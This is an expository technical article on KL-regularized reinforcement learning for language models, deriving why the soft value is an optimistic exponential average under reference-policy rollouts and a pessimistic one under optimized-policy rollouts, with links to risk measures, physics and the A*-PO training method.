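# Optimism and pessimism in value estimates as a function of the rollout policy

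## KL-regularized training and exponential utility

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives each possible action or answer a probability, by shifting probability towards those that earn a higher reward. A rollout is one complete answer or trajectory sampled from a policy, together with its reward. In the simplest case, the value of a situation, such as a prompt or a half-written answer, is the mean reward of the rollouts that start there, so it depends on which policy produces them.

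Many training methods, especially those for language models, add a penalty for moving away from the policy where training began. With this penalty, "value" becomes the logarithm of an average of exponentials of the reward, and the same number can be computed from either the starting policy's rollouts or the fully trained policy's. The calculation from the starting policy's rollouts gives extra weight to good outcomes, so the value is above that policy's mean reward, while the calculation from the trained policy's rollouts gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so the value is below that policy's mean reward. Explaining this requires the penalized objective from reinforcement learning and exponential utility from the economics of risk.

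### The objective and its optimum

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers and then train a language model to write answers that score well. The reward model is an approximation, so a policy trained only to maximize the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy, π_ref, usually the same language model after fine-tuning on example answers. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reference policy contains the model's fluency, its tendency to follow instructions and information about which answers are reasonable. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for catalytic materials, lists "language degradation, format drift, or 'exploitative outputs'"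 as the dangers of drifting too far from the reference policy.

For a single prompt the objective is

J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the mean reward of the policy's rollouts. The second contains the KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))], which is the average log ratio of the two policies' probabilities over answers y sampled from π. It is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Each nat of divergence lowers the objective by β units of reward, where β is the temperature.

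Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly half the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A policy that is always correct, and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged, doubles the probability of each correct answer, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Its mean reward is 0.5 higher. At β = 1 the KL penalty of 0.69 exceeds that gain, so the reference policy scores better on the regularized objective. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.07, and the always-correct policy scores much better.

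The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so in practice developers apply the penalty token by token. They can subtract β times the log ratio at each token and add the reward model's score at the end, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes. *CatalyticMLLM* divides the summed log ratio by the answer's length, so each nat is penalized less in a long answer than in a short one. The closed form derived below assumes the same penalty per nat for every answer, so it holds only approximately in that case. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a run in which the trainers periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy, so that a reward for brevity cannot make the model suddenly forget how to reason. In such a run, the optimum below is relative to the latest reference policy and changes with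 each reset.

With a fixed π_ref and a fixed β, a few lines of algebra give the best policy. Let Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)], the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's rollouts, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Division by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log Z + β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)). Put this into the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

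E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

Only the last term depends on π. It is never positive, and it vanishes exactly when π = π*. So π*, the optimized policy, is the unique optimum, and the highest achievable value of the objective, the soft value, is

V* = β log Z = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)].

The identity also measures the shortfall of every other policy, which is β times its KL divergence from π*. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, call it a "remarkable equation" that they had not found in the literature on this kind of reinforcement learning. It was there, though under another name. Richemond and Maginnis (2017), in *A Short Variational Proof of Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q*, prove it as the Donsker–Varadhan formula, familiar from the theory of large deviations, and note that physicists know the same result as the Gibbs variational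 principle. (Their printed identity lacks the factor of temperature in front of the logarithm; their formula for V* has it.)

The optimized policy is the reference policy tilted towards reward. If the reference policy finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by β, the optimized policy makes the better one e (about 2.7) times as likely as the other. An answer with zero probability under π_ref stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. Suppose one answer has reward 1 and reference probability e⁻⁵⁰, and all others have reward 0. Moving all probability onto that answer gives a KL divergence of 50 nats from π_ref, so the answer has next to no effect on V* until β drops to about 0.02.

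Cohen and colleagues offer a second interpretation, for rewards that are never above zero. In their programming problems, a solution gets a reward of 0 if it passes all the tests and −1 if it fails. Then exp(r/β) lies between 0 and 1, so it can be treated as the probability of an imaginary event, "success", given the answer. The reference policy is a prior over answers, π* is the posterior after learning that success occurred, and V* is β times the log-probability of success under the prior. When β is small, a failing solution has almost no chance of counting as a success, so π* is close to the reference policy restricted to solutions that pass. It keeps the variety of those solutions, whereas ordinary reward maximization can settle on one.

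### Exponential utility

The expression for V* is much older than language models. In the theory of choice under risk, a utility function u gives each outcome a number, and an agent with that function picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is the sure reward C that the agent values as much as the gamble, so that u(C) = E[u(X)]. Exponential utility comes in two versions. With u(x) = exp(x/β), utility climbs ever more steeply as the reward rises, and solving for C gives the optimistic formula,

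C = β log E[exp(X/β)].

With u(x) = −exp(−x/β), utility flattens out at the top and plunges at the bottom, and the result is the pessimistic formula,

C = −β log E[exp(−X/β)].

The optimistic and pessimistic formulas differ only in the sign of the exponent and the matching sign in front, which turns the answer back into units of reward. Consider a fair coin toss with a reward of 0 or 1, which has a mean of 0.5. With β = 1, the exponentials in the optimistic formula are 1 and 2.718, their average is 1.859, and the logarithm of that is 0.620. In the pessimistic formula the exponentials are 1 and 0.368, their average is 0.684, and minus its logarithm is 0.380. An agent that uses the optimistic formula is risk-seeking and would refuse a sure 0.6 in order to toss the coin, while one that uses the pessimistic formula is risk-averse and would accept a sure 0.4 to avoid the toss.

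The optimistic and pessimistic formulas fall on opposite sides of the mean for any reward that varies, as they do for the coin. The exponential function is convex, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so E[exp(X/β)] ≥ exp(E[X]/β). Taking logarithms and multiplying by β shows that the optimistic formula is at least E[X]. The same step applied to −X shows that the pessimistic formula is at most E[X]. Equality holds only if the reward is constant.

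The gap depends on how much the rewards vary compared with β. For large β the two formulas are approximately

E[X] + Var(X)/(2β) and E[X] − Var(X)/(2β),

an expansion that Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, use to relate exponential utility to methods that trade mean against variance. The coin has variance 0.25. At β = 10 the expansion gives 0.5125 and 0.4875, right to four decimals. At β = 1 it gives 0.625 where the exact optimistic value is 0.620, and at β = 0.1 it is useless: it predicts 1.75 for a gamble that never pays more than 1, while the exact figures are 0.931 and 0.069.

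As β → ∞, both formulas tend to the mean reward. As β → 0, the optimistic formula tends to the largest reward that has positive probability, and the pessimistic formula tends to the smallest. For V*, this means that an infinite KL penalty weight keeps the policy at π_ref, so the value is the mean reward under π_ref. As the weight goes to zero, the value approaches the largest reward that π_ref produces with positive probability.

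If every outcome of a gamble rises by a fixed amount m, both formulas rise by exactly m, so the agent's attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much it already has. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, a survey of the mathematics of financial risk, credit Bruno de Finetti with the converse: a certainty equivalent that shifts with sure amounts in this way must be exponential, counting the plain mean as the limiting case. They also show that the certainty equivalent of a sum of independent gambles is the sum of their certainty equivalents, so the gap to the mean does not average out. For example, a hundred independent coin tosses, each paying 0 or 1, have a mean total of 50 and an optimistic value of 62 at β = 1.

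Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, brought this kind of utility into sequential decision-making. A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent's actions and chance together determine the next state and the reward. They maximized the certainty equivalent of total reward under constant risk sensitivity, rather than the usual mean, and gave procedures for finding the best policy over finite and infinite horizons.

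### A mean under a price

Exponential utility and the KL penalty meet in one formula. The derivation of V* never used the fact that π_ref was a language model, so it holds for any distribution p over outcomes:

β log E_p[exp(r/β)] = max over q of { E_q[r] + (−β) · KL(q‖p) }.

Replacing r by −r and reversing the sign of both sides gives the companion:

−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)] = min over q of { E_q[r] + β · KL(q‖p) }.

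So an exponential average under p equals an ordinary mean under another distribution q, adjusted by a KL penalty for moving from p to q. In the first line, q is the best case, which maximizes the mean reward minus the penalty. In the second, it is the worst case, chosen by an imaginary opponent to minimize the mean reward plus the penalty. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025) state both versions together in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* and observe that one expression covers both solutions. In terms of rewards, q is proportional to p · exp(r/β) for the best case and to p · exp(−r/β) for the worst.

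For the coin at β = 1, the best-case q raises the probability of the 1 from 0.5 to 0.731. The mean is then also 0.731, and subtracting the KL divergence of 0.111 nats gives 0.620, the optimistic value found above. The worst-case q lowers the probability to 0.269, and adding the same KL divergence gives 0.380, the pessimistic value.

V* is risk-seeking because training can make the reference policy's good rollouts more frequent, so they count for more than bad ones. Doing so incurs a KL penalty, and the exponential average is the result of trading reward against that penalty optimally. A developer who sets β is therefore not choosing an attitude to risk. Granados and Pacheco make this point about trust-region methods, a related family whose KL term is meant to keep training stable, not to express a risk preference.

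The worst-case version also appears in finance. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, defined a broad class of risk measures and proved that, under mild conditions, each equals the worst case, over alternative probability models, of the expected loss minus a penalty for the model. Others, including David Heath, independently reached the same extension. In one of their examples, which uses an exponential loss function, the penalty is relative entropy, another name for KL divergence. Föllmer and Schied (2008), in the encyclopedia entry *Convex and coherent risk measures*, call the result the entropic risk measure. A bank or regulator that uses it accepts that its model p may be wrong and considers alternatives, with a larger penalty for those further from p.

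### Signs and words

Fields differ in which quantity they average and in whether they use a parameter or its reciprocal, so a formula copied from one field to another can easily turn risk-seeking into risk-aversion. In finance, the quantity is a capital requirement, the sum a position needs to become acceptable, so a high number is bad. Control engineers usually minimize costs. In *Entropic Risk Measures on Wiener Space*, Föllmer (2026) uses β for the degree of risk aversion, which is the reciprocal of a temperature. Four of these works use the following conventions.

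| Work | Quantity averaged | Expression | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | reward r | β log E[exp(r/β)] | the optimistic formula; β is the temperature |
| Granados and Pacheco | total reward R | (1/β) log E[exp(βR)] | optimistic for β > 0, pessimistic for β < 0; the size of β is 1/temperature |
| Föllmer | financial position X | (1/β) log E[exp(−βX)] | minus the pessimistic formula; β is 1/temperature |
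| Bhole and colleagues | cost f | −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λf)] | with reward −f: minus the optimistic formula for λ > 0, minus the pessimistic for λ < 0; the size of λ is 1/temperature |

Bhole and colleagues use "optimistic" for an agent that plans as if its surroundings would behave favorably. A value estimate is optimistic in a narrower sense if it lies above the mean reward of the policy that produced the rollouts, and pessimistic if it lies below. Neither word means that the estimate is wrong. In the coin example, V* is 0.620, which is exactly what the best policy achieves after subtracting the KL penalty. This value is optimistic for rollouts from the reference policy, whose mean reward is 0.5, and pessimistic for rollouts from the best policy, whose mean reward before the penalty is 0.731.

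## One value computed from two policies

A prompt on which the reference policy usually fails shows how rollouts from either policy lead to the same V*.

### A prompt with a 20% success rate

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt correctly in 20% of its rollouts, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and β = 0.5. Then exp(r/β) is e² ≈ 7.389 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average over the reference policy's rollouts is

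Z = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 7.389 = 2.278,

so V* = 0.5 × log 2.278 = 0.412. This is the optimistic formula, and the result is about twice the reference policy's mean reward of 0.2.

The optimized policy multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 7.389/2.278 = 3.244 and that of each wrong answer by 1/2.278 = 0.439. Its success rate is therefore 64.9%. Now take someone who has only the rewards of this policy's rollouts and the value of β. In the pessimistic formula the exponentials exp(−r/β) are 0.135 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, and their average is

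0.649 × 0.135 + 0.351 × 1 = 0.439.

Multiplying the logarithm of 0.439 by −0.5 gives 0.412 again. The second calculation used neither Z nor the reference policy's success rate.

### Why the two averages agree

The average in the second calculation, 0.439, is the reciprocal of the average in the first, 2.278. This holds for any reward function. Writing out the definition of π* gives

E_π*[exp(−r/β)] = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−r(y)/β) / Z = Σ π_ref(y) / Z = 1/Z.

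Training multiplied each answer's probability by exp(r/β), the pessimistic formula multiplies by exp(−r/β), and the two factors cancel. What remains is the sum of the reference probabilities, which is one, divided by Z. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β turns this into the two-formula identity:

β log E_ref[exp(r/β)] = V* = −β log E_π*[exp(−r/β)].

A stronger statement lies behind it. The earlier expression for the reward in terms of π* becomes, for every single answer y,

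V* = r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)).

For a correct answer this is 1 − 0.5 × log 3.244 = 0.412, and for a wrong one it is 0 − 0.5 × log 0.439 = 0.412. If both policies' probabilities are known, one rollout from any source is enough to compute the value. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) bases a training method on this equation, fitting the log ratio to the reward by least squares on rollouts from an older copy of the model. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same fact through importance weights, which correct for sampling from one distribution when the target is another. When the sampling distribution equals the target, every weight equals Z, so their variance is zero.

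The optimistic and pessimistic formulas need rewards alone, without any probabilities. In exchange, the user must know which policy produced the rollouts.

The identity also holds for a partial answer, because π* restricted to that answer's continuations is still the reference policy times exp(r/β), with a normalizing constant that depends on the partial answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) defines the value of a partial answer recursively, working back from the final reward with one exponential average per step. This is equivalent to a single exponential average over the reference policy's complete continuations. By the cancellation above, the pessimistic average over the optimized policy's continuations gives the same number.

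### The distance to each mean

Averaging the equation for single answers over each policy in turn shows how far V* lies from the two mean rewards:

V* = E_ref[r] + β · KL(π_ref‖π*)

V* = E_π*[r] − β · KL(π*‖π_ref).

In the example, KL(π_ref‖π*) is 0.423 nats, so V* exceeds the reference policy's mean reward of 0.2 by 0.5 × 0.423 = 0.212. KL(π*‖π_ref) is 0.474 nats, so V* is below the optimized policy's mean reward of 0.649 by 0.5 × 0.474 = 0.237. Both calculations give V* = 0.412.

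The upper gap is the KL penalty on the optimized policy. The lower gap is the reference policy's shortfall on the regularized objective, where its score is its mean reward because it has no KL penalty. Zhang derives the lower gap separately, but both gaps follow from the shortfall equation, which Cohen and colleagues found remarkable and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* calls a "standard fact". Substituting π_ref for π in that equation gives the lower gap, and substituting π* gives the upper one.

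The gaps add up to the full rise in mean reward, from 0.2 to 0.649. The penalty offsets 0.237 of this 0.449 gain, so the objective improves by 0.212. The gain equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences. *Thermodynamic assessment of probability distribution divergencies and Bayesian model comparison* (Vitoratou and Ntzoufras, 2013) traces this sum to Harold Jeffreys's work of 1946.

V* therefore always lies between the two policies' means. *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) bounds the same exponential average between the reference policy's mean and the highest reward any answer earns. Here the highest reward is 1, so the optimized policy's mean of 0.649 is a much tighter upper bound.

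The gaps themselves also have a ceiling when rewards are bounded. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on exponential averages, limits each gap to 1/(8β), which is 0.25 in the example. Richemond and Maginnis use Hoeffding's bound to limit the gain in mean reward by the square root of a KL divergence. For rewards between 0 and 1 their inequality becomes

E_π*[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ √(KL(π*‖π_ref)/2),

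or 0.487 in the example, against an actual gain of 0.449.

### The opponent who undoes the training

In the pessimistic formula, an imaginary opponent shifts the distribution towards low rewards, with a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence. Starting from π*, the worst-case distribution is proportional to π* · exp(−r/β), so it equals π_ref. Similarly, the best-case distribution starting from π_ref is π*.

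So the opponent, who wants the lowest sum of success rate and penalty, does best by undoing the training exactly. This lowers the success rate from 64.9% to 20% and adds a penalty of 0.212, for a total of 0.412. Stopping at a success rate of 40% would reduce the penalty to 0.064 but raise the total to 0.464. Lowering the success rate to 10% would raise the penalty to 0.330 and the total to 0.430.

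This explains why each gap equation pairs rollouts from one policy with the mean reward of the other. The optimistic formula takes its rollouts from π_ref and equals the mean reward of π* minus a penalty. The pessimistic formula takes its rollouts from π* and equals the mean reward of π_ref plus a penalty. The pessimism removes the part of π*'s mean reward that the KL penalty cancels, and does not reflect doubt about the rewards themselves, which may be perfectly accurate.

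### The wrong formula for the rollouts

With two formulas and two sets of rollouts, the example has four combinations:

| | Reference rollouts (mean 0.2) | Optimized rollouts (mean 0.649) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic formula | 0.412 | 0.819 |
| Pessimistic formula | 0.095 | 0.412 |

The optimistic formula on the optimized policy's rollouts gives 0.819, twice the correct value and well above the mean reward of the best policy. The pessimistic formula on the reference policy's rollouts gives 0.095, less than half of what the reference policy earns without training. Differing sign conventions can lead to the second mistake. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), for example, uses a positive β for risk aversion, which gives the pessimistic formula.

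Each mistaken result is the correct value for a different problem. The developer would get a soft value of 0.819 by making the optimized policy the new reference policy and training again at β = 0.5. An opponent could achieve 0.095 by training π_ref to fail under the same penalty.

Lower temperatures make the error worse. At β = 0.1 the soft value of the same prompt is 0.839, while the pessimistic formula on reference rollouts gives 0.022.

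### A path between the policies

The two policies are the ends of a continuous family,

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(λ r(y)/β) / Z_λ, with Z_λ = E_ref[exp(λ r/β)].

π_λ is the reference policy at λ = 0 and the optimized policy at λ = 1. For λ between 0 and 1, it is the optimal policy when the KL penalty coefficient is β/λ instead of β, so varying λ gives the optimal policy for every coefficient larger than β.

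Differentiating β log Z_λ with respect to λ brings down a factor of r from the exponent:

d/dλ (β log Z_λ) = E_ref[r · exp(λ r/β)] / Z_λ = E_π_λ[r].

The slope of β log Z_λ is therefore the mean reward of π_λ. Since Z_0 = 1, β log Z_λ starts at zero, and at λ = 1 it equals V*. Integrating the slope gives

V* = ∫₀¹ E_π_λ[r] dλ.

So V* is an ordinary mean reward, averaged evenly over all the policies on the path. In the physics literature this calculation is called thermodynamic integration. For the example prompt, the path looks like this:

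| λ | Temperature at which π_λ is optimal | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.292 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.405 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.528 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.649 |

The mean reward never falls along the path, because its slope is the variance of the reward under π_λ divided by β. Brekelmans, Masrani and colleagues (2020) use this in *All in the Exponential Family* to bound the integral when fitting statistical models with hidden variables. Using the mean at the left end of each interval gives a lower bound, and using the mean at the right end gives an upper bound. They prove that the error of each bound is a sum of KL divergences between neighbouring distributions on the path, here multiplied by β. With a single interval, the bounds in the example are the mean rewards at the two ends of the path, 0.2 and 0.649. With the four intervals in the table, they tighten to 0.356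 and 0.468. Vitoratou and Ntzoufras instead join the points with straight lines, which gives 0.4123 for the example, compared with an exact value of 0.4116.

The shape of the curve determines which gap is larger. When the reference policy succeeds 20% of the time, the variance is 0.16 at the start of the path and 0.228 at the end, so the mean reward climbs slowly at first and V* lies closer to the reference policy's mean. If it succeeded half the time, the variance would fall along the path, and V* would be 0.717, which is 0.217 above the reference policy's mean and 0.164 below the optimized policy's.

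Because the mean reward rises continuously from below V* to above it, it equals V* somewhere on the way. In the example this happens at λ ≈ 0.51, where the success rate is 41.2%. The policy at that point is the optimum for a temperature of about 0.97, and its plain average reward, with no exponentials, is the soft value at β = 0.5. It is also equally far from both ends of the path: its KL divergence is 0.116 nats from π_ref and 0.116 nats from π*. This follows from averaging the equation for single answers over an arbitrary policy π, which gives

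E_π[r] − V* = β · (KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π*)).

The left side is zero exactly when the two divergences are equal. Vitoratou and Ntzoufras prove this for general paths of the same kind and show that, where they are equal, both divergences are the Chernoff information, which statisticians use to bound the error rate when deciding which of two distributions produced some data. They note that a single simulation at this point would be enough to find the value, but that the location of the point is rarely known.

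The mismatched results are also averages along the path, if λ is allowed to go outside the range from 0 to 1. With rollouts from π_λ, the optimistic formula averages the mean reward from λ to λ + 1, and the pessimistic formula averages it from λ − 1 to λ. Both correct pairings therefore average from 0 to 1. The optimistic formula with rollouts from π_1 gives 0.819, the average from 1 to 2, where the success rate rises from 64.9% to 93.2%. The pessimistic formula with rollouts from π_0 gives 0.095, the average from −1 to 0, where the success rate rises from 3.3% to 20%.

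### The same pair in physics and statistics

Physicists and statisticians used the two formulas long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. Their versions differ from the one above mainly in names:

| Field | Starting distribution | Factor | Resulting distribution | Logarithm of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularized training | reference policy | exp(r/β) | optimized policy | V*/β |
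| Bayesian statistics | prior | likelihood of the data | posterior | log marginal likelihood |
| Statistical physics | equilibrium state A | exp(−ΔH/kT) | equilibrium state B | −ΔF/kT |

In the last row, ΔH is the difference in energy when the same arrangement of particles is subject to the forces of state B instead of state A, kT is the temperature in units of energy, and ΔF is the difference in free energy, which determines for instance how readily a molecule dissolves. The method is called free-energy perturbation. Jarzynski, in *Rare events and the convergence of exponentially averaged work values*, gives it as a forward and a reverse identity:

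E_A[exp(−ΔH/kT)] = exp(−ΔF/kT)

E_B[exp(+ΔH/kT)] = exp(+ΔF/kT).

If A is π_ref, B is π*, kT is β and ΔH is −r, then ΔF is −V*. The forward identity becomes the optimistic formula, and the reverse identity becomes the pessimistic one.

Jarzynski's example is a dense fluid to which one more particle is added. In state A the extra particle does not interact with the others, and in state B it repels them like any other particle. The forward calculation inserts the particle and the reverse calculation deletes it. In samples from state A the extra particle usually overlaps another one, where insertion would take an enormous amount of energy, so these samples add almost nothing to the average. The rare samples in which the particle lies in an empty cavity dominate the average, and such arrangements are typical of state B. Jarzynski shows that, in general, the samples that dominate the average in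 one direction are the typical samples of the other.

The example prompt shows the same duality. Correct answers contribute 1.478 of the optimistic average of 2.278, or 64.9%, which is the optimized policy's success rate. Wrong answers contribute 0.351 of the pessimistic average of 0.439, or 80%, which is the reference policy's failure rate. In both averages, an answer's share equals its probability under the policy that did not produce the rollouts.

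*Comparison of free energy methods for molecular systems* gives both the forward and reverse estimates for a path divided into steps. Each step applies one of the formulas between neighbouring distributions, and the results are added. With one stop at λ = 0.5, the optimistic formula gives 0.148 for the first half of the example path and 0.264 for the second, which again totals 0.412. The forward and reverse totals agree exactly only for complete averages. *Satisfying the fluctuation theorem in free energy calculations with Hamiltonian replica exchange* (2007) notes that they generally differ in simulations with finite samples.

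Statisticians need the same quantity to compare models. They call it the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the observed data, averaged over everything the model leaves uncertain. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) describes two basic ways to estimate it. Likelihood weighting draws parameters from the prior and averages the likelihood. The harmonic mean estimator (Newton and Raftery, 1994) draws parameters from the posterior, averages the reciprocal of the likelihood and inverts the result. If the likelihood is 7.389 for a fifth of the prior and 1 for the rest, both methods give 2.278. Grosse and colleagues expect both to do badly on realistic problems with a limited number of samples.

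Zhao and colleagues apply the pair to language models. They bound log Z from below with samples from an approximate distribution and from above with samples from the exact target, and show that the errors are KL divergences in opposite directions. In the simplest case, with single rollouts and the reference policy as the approximation, the bounds are the two mean rewards divided by β. The method is meant partly to detect fine-tuned models that have stopped producing some kinds of good answers. In such a model, the divergence from the model to the target, which fine-tuning reduces, can be small even though the divergence from the target to the model is large.

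### Conditions for the identity

The optimistic formula, applied to reference rollouts, requires only that the averages are finite and that the answer determines the reward. The pessimistic formula, applied to optimized rollouts, requires two more conditions.

The pessimistic formula requires the optimized policy to give some probability to every answer that the reference policy can produce. Finite rewards guarantee this, since exp(r/β) is then never zero. A ban amounts to a reward of minus infinity, so the optimized policy gives banned answers zero probability. Suppose that 30% of the reference policy's answers in the example break a rule and are banned, 50% earn 0 and 20% earn 1. The soft value is then 0.341, but the pessimistic formula gives 0.519, because the banned answers never appear in the optimized policy's rollouts. To undo the training, the opponent would have to bring back answers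 that π* rules out. *Risk-Sensitive Investment Management via Free Energy-Entropy Duality* (2026), which takes the best-case formula from work by Dai Pra and coauthors (1996), explicitly excludes such shifts. Jarzynski likewise excludes particles with perfectly hard cores from the perturbation method, since their energy is infinite when they overlap.

Software can cause the same problem with ordinary rewards, because many systems discard unlikely tokens when they generate text. If this removed every wrong answer from the optimized policy's rollouts, the pessimistic formula would give 1. Zhang assumes that both policies can produce the same answers, and defines the sampling policy by the probabilities the software used after any changes of this kind.

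The second requirement is that the policy be exactly optimal for the stated β and π_ref. The cancellation in the proof fails for any other tilt, so the formula can be wrong for a policy still in training. For example, it gives 0.215 at λ = 0.5, halfway along the path. However, when the highest possible reward is known, rejection sampling, which Zhao and colleagues mention, can produce exact samples from π* without training. For the example prompt, this means drawing answers from the reference policy, keeping every correct one and keeping each wrong one with probability e⁻² ≈ 0.135. About 31% of the answers are kept, and 64.9% of those are correct.

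Both formulas require a deterministic reward, which Zhang and Cohen and colleagues assume explicitly. Suppose instead that the grader ignores the answer and awards 1 at random in 20% of cases. Training cannot raise the expected reward, so the optimized policy is the reference policy and V* is 0.2. The rewards have the same distribution as those of the reference policy in the example, so the optimistic formula still gives 0.412 and the pessimistic formula gives 0.095.

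## Estimating the value from reference-policy rollouts

Because the reference policy stays fixed, a developer can collect the rollouts for the optimistic formula before training begins, in parallel and without computing gradients. In practice, the average covers only a handful of answers per prompt, so it is noisy, and taking its logarithm turns that noise into a systematic error.

### Regression on the optimal advantage

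Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, base a training method called A*-PO on the optimistic formula. They mainly consider questions with checkable answers, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The method has two stages:

1. For each training prompt, sample N answers from π_ref and compute V̂ = β log((1/N) Σ exp(r_i/β)). Optionally, drop the prompts whose N answers are all wrong.
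2. At each training step, sample one answer y per prompt from the current policy, and take a few gradient steps to reduce the squared error (β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − (r(y) − V̂))².

The difference r − V*, called the optimal advantage, equals β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) for every answer. So if V̂ equals V*, π* reduces the squared error to zero, whichever policy generated the answers.

Other methods compare each reward with the mean reward of the current policy, which changes throughout training. PPO trains a second network to predict this mean. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt at every step and uses the group's average. V* does not change during training, so A*-PO estimates it once and then needs only one new answer per prompt at each step.

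### Too low on average

The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the expected logarithm of a sample average is below the logarithm of the true average. V̂ is therefore too low on average. In the running example, with a success rate of 0.2 and β = 0.5, the expected estimate depends on the number of rollouts as follows:

| Rollouts N | Expected estimate | Chance that no answer is correct |
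|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.330 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.370 | 17% |
| 32 | 0.402 | 0.08% |
| no limit | 0.412 | 0 |

With a single rollout, the logarithm undoes the exponential and V̂ is just that rollout's reward, so its expectation is the reference policy's mean. More rollouts raise the expected estimate from that mean towards V*. For large N the shortfall is approximately

(β/2N) · Var(exp(r/β)) / Z²,

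or 0.315/N in the example. Doubling the number of rollouts then halves it.

Brantley and colleagues bound the total error, bias and noise together, on the assumption that the reference policy solves every training prompt with probability at least v > 0. For binary rewards the value depends only on the success rate p, through β log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)). The slope of this function is at most β times the smaller of e^(1/β) − 1 and 1/p. Hoeffding's inequality limits the distance between the sampled and the true success rate, and multiplying that distance by the slope gives, up to a constant factor,

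|V̂ − V*| ≤ β · min(e^(1/β) − 1, 1/v) · √(log(M/δ)/N)

for all M training prompts at once, with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

At β = 0.1, the factor e^(1/β) − 1 is about 22,000, so at low temperatures the guarantee depends on 1/v. The stated assumption is not enough to justify that part of the bound, because the slope has to stay small all the way from the true success rate to the sampled one, and the sampled rate can be zero even when v is not. For example, with a success rate of 0.2 and β = 0.001, eight answers contain no correct one 17% of the time. V̂ is then 0 while V* is 0.998, yet the bound would put the error below 0.01 for a training set of several thousand prompts. The 1/v part of the bound becomes reliable only when N is large enough, roughly log(M/δ)/v, for nearly every prompt's sample to include a correct answer.

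### Rare successes

If no sampled answer is correct, every exponential equals 1 and V̂ is 0 at any temperature, although the true value can be far higher. Suppose the reference policy solves a prompt 1% of the time and β = 0.1, so V* is 0.540. About 92% of eight-answer samples contain no correct answer and give an estimate of 0. A sample with one correct answer gives 0.792. The expected estimate is 0.061, and no sample gives an estimate near 0.540.

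As β falls, V̂ approaches the largest sampled reward. Brantley and colleagues note that for binary rewards, this maximum is pass@N, which is 1 if at least one of the N answers is correct and 0 otherwise.

*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts the critical sample size at around 1/p rollouts for a prompt with success rate p. Below that threshold, the paper's bound on the error in log Z can be as large as 1/β, the full range of r/β. With N rollouts above it, the squared error shrinks in proportion to (1 − p)/(pN), regardless of the temperature. A prompt with a 1% success rate therefore needs well over a hundred rollouts.

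Brantley and colleagues accept this limit and do not expect training to solve problems that the reference policy fails fifty times in a row. They also tested the optional filter that drops unsolved prompts. With N = 8, it cut training time by 28%, and the resulting model was the most accurate in that comparison. The filter is crude, however, because with eight answers per prompt it also drops 17% of the prompts that the reference policy solves one time in five.

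### The A*-PO experiments

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and N = 8. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 7,500 questions from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. MATH500 is a test set of 500 problems, and REBEL is a method that fits the differences in reward between pairs of answers.

| Method | MATH500 accuracy | Training time (hours) | KL from π_ref |
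|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.8% | – | – |
| PPO | 74.4% | 20.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2% | 20.2 | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 74.6% | 14.7 | 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 76.2% | 11.0 | 0.078 |

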